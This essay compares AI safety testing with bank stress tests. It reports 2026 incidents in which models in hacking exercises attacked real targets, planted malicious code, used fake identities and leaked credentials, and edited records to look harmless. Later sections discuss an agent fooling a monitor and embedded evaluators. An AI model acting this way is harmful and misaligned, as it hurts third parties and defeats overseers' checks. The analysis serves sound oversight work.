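Some of the facts came out quickly that year. On 27 July, OpenAI said that two of its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026). The next day, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's own testing systems.

AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber-attacks to measure the models' full capabilities. In ten of the runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented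 identities to press a real maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but it admitted that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed (Anthropic, 2026). The model then used a password or similar credential leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

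Before these incidents, Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour, including reckless attempts to finish a task and a habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence. Its pre-release audits did not show how severe the behaviour could become. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The incidents revealed a situation that the testers had left out, roughly as Dexia's collapse had done for bank tests.

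Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs, but this offers limited reassurance. Even if all five had the same underlying rate, by the rule of three that rate could be almost 7%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

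The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company didn't discover it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer with a record of every action overlooked a real attack for seven months, so an ordinary customer could take much longer to notice one.

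Complete records did not settle the cause either. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found similarly that in replicas of AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that nothing is real. That seems right, at least when the model has such poor reasons for thinking nothing is real.

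It is less clear whether newer models are better. In Anthropic's replica of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. The accident exposed a fault within days, but months later the experts still couldn't agree on how far it had been repaired.

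Near misses of this kind could still shorten the wait to learn whether a verdict was right, because they are more common than severe harm. If one near miss in 50 turned into severe harm, a model with a 1% yearly chance of severe harm would have a near miss every two years on average. Six model-years without a near miss would be as informative as 300 without severe harm. But nobody knows the real ratio, and it probably changes as models become more capable.

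A developer can also learn sooner that a verdict was wrong by monitoring how the model behaves when its own staff use it. Anthropic reviewed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before letting staff use it more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use, and concludes that tests before release can't be the main means of control. A government tester benefits from this later evidence only if the developer shares it.

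Learning from accidents can also delay testing. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), was not ready to resume most of its testing until around the start of October. For about two months, developers were releasing new models while the institute was less able to test them.

The incidents don't test the largest risks. Anthropic's and AISI's incidents all began when someone asked a model to hack something while its usual safeguards were off, so they can't show whether those safeguards would stop a criminal. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely it is in other settings. The incidents also give no evidence about biological weapons, where nobody can responsibly let a model help with a real attack to see whether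 it succeeds.

Finally, these models were fairly easy to catch. In Anthropic's four incidents, they stuck to their assigned task and did not try to hide what they had done. In AISI's worst case, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but only after someone had challenged it in public. A model that behaved well for years and misbehaved only when the stakes were high would build up the same clean record as a safe one, and no one could tell the two apart from 300 model-years of such records.

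## Ways to keep a test aimed at finding problems

A tester can't wait 300 model-years to learn that its test was too lenient, so it has to design the test to make problems likely to surface and hard for officials to hide. Economists and bank supervisors have developed several ways to do this, some of which apply better to AI than others.

### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test starts with a chosen loss or failure and works back to the most likely events that would cause it. The Bank of England ran one in 2020. GlobalCapital's *The FIG Idea*, a column on the 2016 tests, notes that people hear little about reverse tests, perhaps because the tests require thinking about a bank's failure. In his essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Aikman recommends them for much the same reason, because they make officials say what it would take to break the system.

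Suppose the invented bank fails when its CET1 ratio falls to the legal minimum of 4.5%. It still earns £18 million in a recession, and once its £200 million of cash is gone it has to sell loans at a 15% discount, business loans first. Several routes lead to failure:

| Route to a 4.5% ratio | Mortgages lost | Business loans lost | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep business recession | 2% | 13.75% | None |
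| Business recession and housing crash | 5% | 10.75% | None |
| Business recession and withdrawals | 2% | 11.1% | £285m |
| Run on sound loans, too fast for earnings to help | 0% | 0% | £560m |

The original test assumed losses of 2% and 10% with no withdrawals, and left the bank at 7%. With withdrawals of £285 million, the bank fails in a recession only slightly worse than the one in the original test. A supervisor who saw this would probably stop inventing harsher recessions and ask why the bank holds so little cash.

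The search takes a lot of work, and its results are only as good as the model. If the model leaves out withdrawals, the search will miss the last two routes. The tester also chooses which failure to start from, and can choose a mild one. The Bank of England's 2020 reverse test started from a loss that the banks could survive, so it did not answer Aikman's question.

An AI tester has to name a harm, because no ratio marks the point at which an AI model fails. Suppose the harm is that an AI agent, writing code inside the company that developed it, hides a flaw in the software that will train the next model. This happens only if the agent tries it and both the monitoring system and a human reviewer miss it. Suppose also that the monitor misses 10% of attempts and the reviewer misses 20% of those, so 2% get through. If the developer will tolerate one success in a million tasks, the agent can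 try it in no more than one task in 20,000. By the rule of three, it takes about 60,000 runs without an attempt to show that the rate is that low.

The agent might learn to fool the monitor, leaving only the reviewer, who lets 20% of attempts through. The agent must then try no more than once in 200,000 tasks, and the tester needs 600,000 clean runs to show this. If the reviewer looks only at work the monitor has flagged, every attempt succeeds and the tester needs three million clean runs. So the tester would do better to find out how reviewers choose what to read than to run another 100,000 tests on the model.

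Working backwards can also change when the tester looks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, concludes that outside testers need to be inside the company during training.

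The method covers only harms that somebody has thought of. The tester may also have to withhold its findings until the developer has fixed the problem.

### Tests without a pass mark

A single scenario shows little about how a bank would do in a different one. GlobalCapital mentions a British mortgage lender that took a capital hit of 8% in the 2014 test, which assumed a domestic property crash, and 1% the next year, when the test assumed a crisis in emerging markets. Aikman proposes that banks report how their capital and cash respond to a range of separate shocks, such as a given fall in commercial property prices or a disruption in the markets where they borrow. No bank would pass or fail, and supervisors would see which banks are sensitive to which shocks. Smaller shocks also keep the models closer to conditions covered by their data.

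Testing shocks separately can understate the damage when they make each other worse. In the invented bank, the original recession alone takes the CET1 ratio from 12% to 7%, and withdrawals of £285 million alone take it from 12% to 11.4%. Those falls add up to 5.6 points, but when both shocks happen together the ratio falls by 6.6 points, to 5.4%. A list of results for single shocks therefore needs some combined scenarios beside it.

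The Bank of England has also run exercises to see how firms affect one another. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, which ended in November 2024, it asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms what they would do in a sudden market shock, and combined their answers. Some of the non-banks were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which a test of one bank at a time could not have found. In December 2025 the Bank launched a second exercise, on private equity and private credit, and planned to report in early 2027. These exercises are limited because they rely on what firms expect they would do, which may not be what they do in a panic.

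AISI and CAISI already test without a pass mark, but they mostly examine one model at a time. This leaves out the risk that many AI agents fail together, which two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), explain in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI agents, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one, and 50 is extremely unlikely. If all the agents run on the same model and fail for the same reason, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. The average is ten in both cases. Nagaraj and Lee call their paper preliminary and their numbers illustrative, but the risk of failing together doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

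In an AI version of the Bank's exercise, the organisers would ask hospitals, banks and software companies what they would do if a model they rely on became unavailable or untrustworthy overnight. A good time to ask would have been the weeks in June 2026 when Anthropic's two most advanced models were off the market.

### Deciding what to do without a verdict

The standard objection to tests with no verdict is that they leave decision-makers without a rule. A minister who receives a map of sensitivities still has to decide whether to delay a model. Without a threshold set in advance, the minister decides after learning which company will suffer, when the pressure to be lenient is greatest. The GlobalCapital column even argues that the real point of stress tests is to give supervisors an occasion to act, for instance by blocking dividends. In 2016, RBS had to find £2 billion because it fell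 below a published threshold.

Banks seem to need a minimum standard somewhere, but it need not be part of the exploratory test. Under Barr's plan to separate the stress test from capital requirements, other rules would set the requirements, and regulators could use the test to look for problems.

For AI, officials could use pre-agreed responses of the kind Mehta proposes. For instance, if an expert can break a model's biological safeguards within one working day, the developer would have to restrict access until it has repaired them. Decision-makers would then have a rule for bad results without treating every other result as certification that the model is safe.

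Like any hurdle, though, a trigger invites argument over results near the line. In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the response to a finding is burdensome,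 lawyers will argue over the difference between 1.97 and 2.0. A response that tightens gradually would give both sides less to dispute.

### Choosing scenarios for what they teach

*Designing Stress Scenarios* (2022), by Cecilia Parlatore and Thomas Philippon, models a stress test as a way for a supervisor to learn how exposed each bank is to each danger. The supervisor asks the banks to report their losses under imagined conditions, learns something from their imperfect answers, and then intervenes. The best scenario depends on what the supervisor is unsure about and what it can do with the answers, so it isn't necessarily the harshest one.

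Their supervisor updates its beliefs with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prior estimate with a noisy measurement. In the simplest case the rule is

v′ = v × n / (v + n)

where v is the variance of the supervisor's estimate before the answer, n is the variance of the error in the answer and v′ is the variance that remains. Variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose a supervisor knows the invented bank's mortgage losses to within about £2 million and its business losses only to within £20 million, and the bank's answers are typically off by £5 million. A housing scenario reduces the first error from £2 million to £1.9 million (4 × 25 / 29 = 3.4, whose square root is 1.9). A business scenario reduces the second from £20 million to £4.9 million. The supervisor should run the business scenario even if it thinks a housing crash is more likely.

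Whether to combine the two shocks also depends on what the supervisor can do with the result. If it can only stop dividends, it needs to know only the bank's total loss, so it may as well combine them. If it can limit business lending specifically, it has to test them separately, because a combined figure won't show which loans caused the losses.

Scenarios chosen this way change every year, which makes it hard to tell whether banks are getting stronger. AI testers lose less by changing their tests, because the old ones go out of date anyway. They learn almost nothing from rerunning a benchmark on a model that already solves nearly every question. Before the 2026 incidents, testers would have learned more from one hacking exercise of the kind that Anthropic's audits had left out than from a great many familiar ones.

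The formula assumes that errors are random, which they aren't if a model behaves better whenever a task looks like a test. Someone testing an AI model may therefore learn most from an exercise that is harder to recognise as a test, even if the task is dull.

### Publishing the test itself

Barr worries that banks will game a model they can see. But Leitner and Williams (2023) point out in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that when the model is secret, banks may avoid useful investments for fear of failing a test whose result they can't predict.

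For example, a bank can earn £1 million by lending to small companies, but it thinks there is a 30% chance that the regulator's secret model treats such loans so harshly that the bank would fail the test, which would cost it £5 million. The expected cost of £1.5 million exceeds the profit, so the bank doesn't lend, even if the loans are sound. If the regulator makes the test easier and the chance of failing drops to 10%, the expected cost falls to £0.5 million and the bank lends. If the regulator publishes the model instead, the bank no longer has to guess, but it will invest heavily in assets whose risk the model underestimates.

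Leitner and Williams show that an easier secret test can solve the problem of over-caution. But they find that some disclosure may be best, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk or capital shortfalls do little damage. Their result doesn't settle the American argument, because Barr and the banks would disagree about how much damage a shortfall does.

The Federal Reserve has chosen disclosure. In late 2025 it invited comment on its stress test models in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), well before the board voted in September for annual consultation. From 2027 the Fed may set capital requirements using models that take the comments into account, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

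The timetable in the Fed's 2025 proposal would limit gaming. According to Mondaq, the Fed would publish draft scenarios by 15 October and final ones by 15 February, and would apply them to banks' balance sheets as of 30 September instead of 31 December. A bank that read the draft in October would be too late to rearrange its loans for that year's test. It would still have time to exploit a flaw that stays in the models from year to year.

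An AI tester could follow the same order of events as a bank stress test. The developer would hand over a fixed version of its model before the tester revealed any questions, and the tester could publish the questions afterwards. It would then need new questions for the next model, which take more work to write than a new recession scenario. The tester can still publish its methods and scoring rules.

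If a secret test could block a release, a developer might train its model to refuse even harmless biology questions to be sure of passing. Such over-caution is a smaller worry for now, because AISI and CAISI can't block a release.

### Who runs the test

Someone other than the supervisor could run a bank's test, though the IMF's results only mildly support this idea. AISI and CAISI don't supervise developers, so they would benefit more from being separate from the officials who promote the industry. A tester could also have a budget fixed for several years, which OFHEO lacked, a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss, and the right to publish without asking permission.

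A tester that is independent of ministers still needs access to the models, and may find it harder to get with fewer friends in government. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026. The refusal may not have been an attempt to avoid bad news, because AISI was still rebuilding its test systems after the summer's incident. Anthropic later let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.2 before release.

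### Promising to publish before the results are in

American law requires the Fed to publish a summary of its stress test results, so officials can't withhold bad ones. They can still make the scenario easier, and publication may hurt a weak bank. An AI tester could promise to name every model it tests and report on each one within a fixed period, even if the details have to wait until the problems are fixed. Outsiders would then notice a missing report, which they couldn't do when CAISI stopped publishing.

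Such a promise does little if the developer can remove findings. The best evidence on how to limit this comes from private arrangements that began in the autumn of 2026. Leading developers had signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. The six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee.

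OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, namely METR, Apollo Research and two organisations that study how models behave and what happens inside them, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent checking how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms from Apollo. The publication rules differ:

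| Assessor and company | What the company can remove | Other limits on what the assessor publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anything in agreed categories of sensitive information; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | No veto over findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | What employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
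| Transluce at OpenAI | On request, intellectual property and other non-public information | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

These terms are better than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but readers had to trust the company to show restraint with every new review. In its November review, METR could at least disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the removed material. Apollo and Transluce can likewise explain how redactions affected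 their conclusions.

METR also has a simple way to show what a company's feedback changes. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of an earlier Anthropic report alongside an updated one and described the differences. A government tester could start doing this right away with almost no extra work.

Even a careful note about redactions leaves readers with a conclusion they can't check. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict on Anthropic's research without the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has the more basic objection that plans for auditing AI companies lack the settled standards accountants use, because nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra would rather publish the evidence so that other researchers can work out what the standards should be.

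### What private assessors can do for a government

Outside assessors working within a company can look at training runs and at models in internal use, which a government tester with a few days' access before release mostly can't. Their work also shows that a company can open its records to outsiders without losing its secrets, which weakens the excuse for refusing access to a public body.

Bank examiners have legal authority that METR lacks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has and METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR's advantage is that it will publish its findings, whereas bank examiners report mostly in confidence.

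OpenAI's assessors have less access than METR has at Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Transluce, one of the assessors, says it has less access than an employee. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce takes no payment and will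 report which requests OpenAI turned down.

The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models matters most to a government, because an accident with one of them could do harm before any pre-deployment evaluation. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to AISI or CAISI. A government that wanted to rely on such work would need a right to the full version. It would also need assessors to ask every developer the same questions, because four assessors with four different assignments can't show which company is the most careless. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) showed that a common exercise is possible, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month.

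Private assessors could do harm if ministers took them as a reason to spend less on public ones. A company can mention METR in an announcement as easily as AISI, and it can end its arrangement with METR when it likes. Transluce writes that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of oversight. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. An important detail will be whether the proposal would let a government choose the evaluators, as regulators choose the examiners for a bank.

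### Checking old verdicts

Supervisors can check their models without waiting for the imagined recession. Frame and colleagues did this with OFHEO's formula, though only after the two firms OFHEO regulated had failed. AI testers could make a similar check possible by attaching forecasts to their reports. Severe harm is too rare to score, so the forecasts could cover smaller events. Suppose a tester examines 20 models and gives each a 10% chance that outsiders will publish a working jailbreak within three months. If outsiders break six of them, the tester was too optimistic, having expected two. The Brier score is a common measure of such errors. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. This tester scores (6 × 0.81 + 14 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.25. A tester who had said 30% would score (6 × 0.49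 + 14 × 0.09) / 20 = 0.21.

AISI has already made rough forecasts that could be checked against events, such as its prediction in May 2026 that models would become harder to monitor. If it put numbers on such predictions, comparing them with outcomes would show whether it is usually too optimistic or too pessimistic. Someone outside the institute should score the forecasts, because a tester that scores its own has the same conflict of interest as a bank supervisor that tests the banks it oversees.

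An official who reports too many clean results would have to explain a poor record on jailbreaks within months, while still in the job. A good record, however, wouldn't prove that a tester can foresee a catastrophe.
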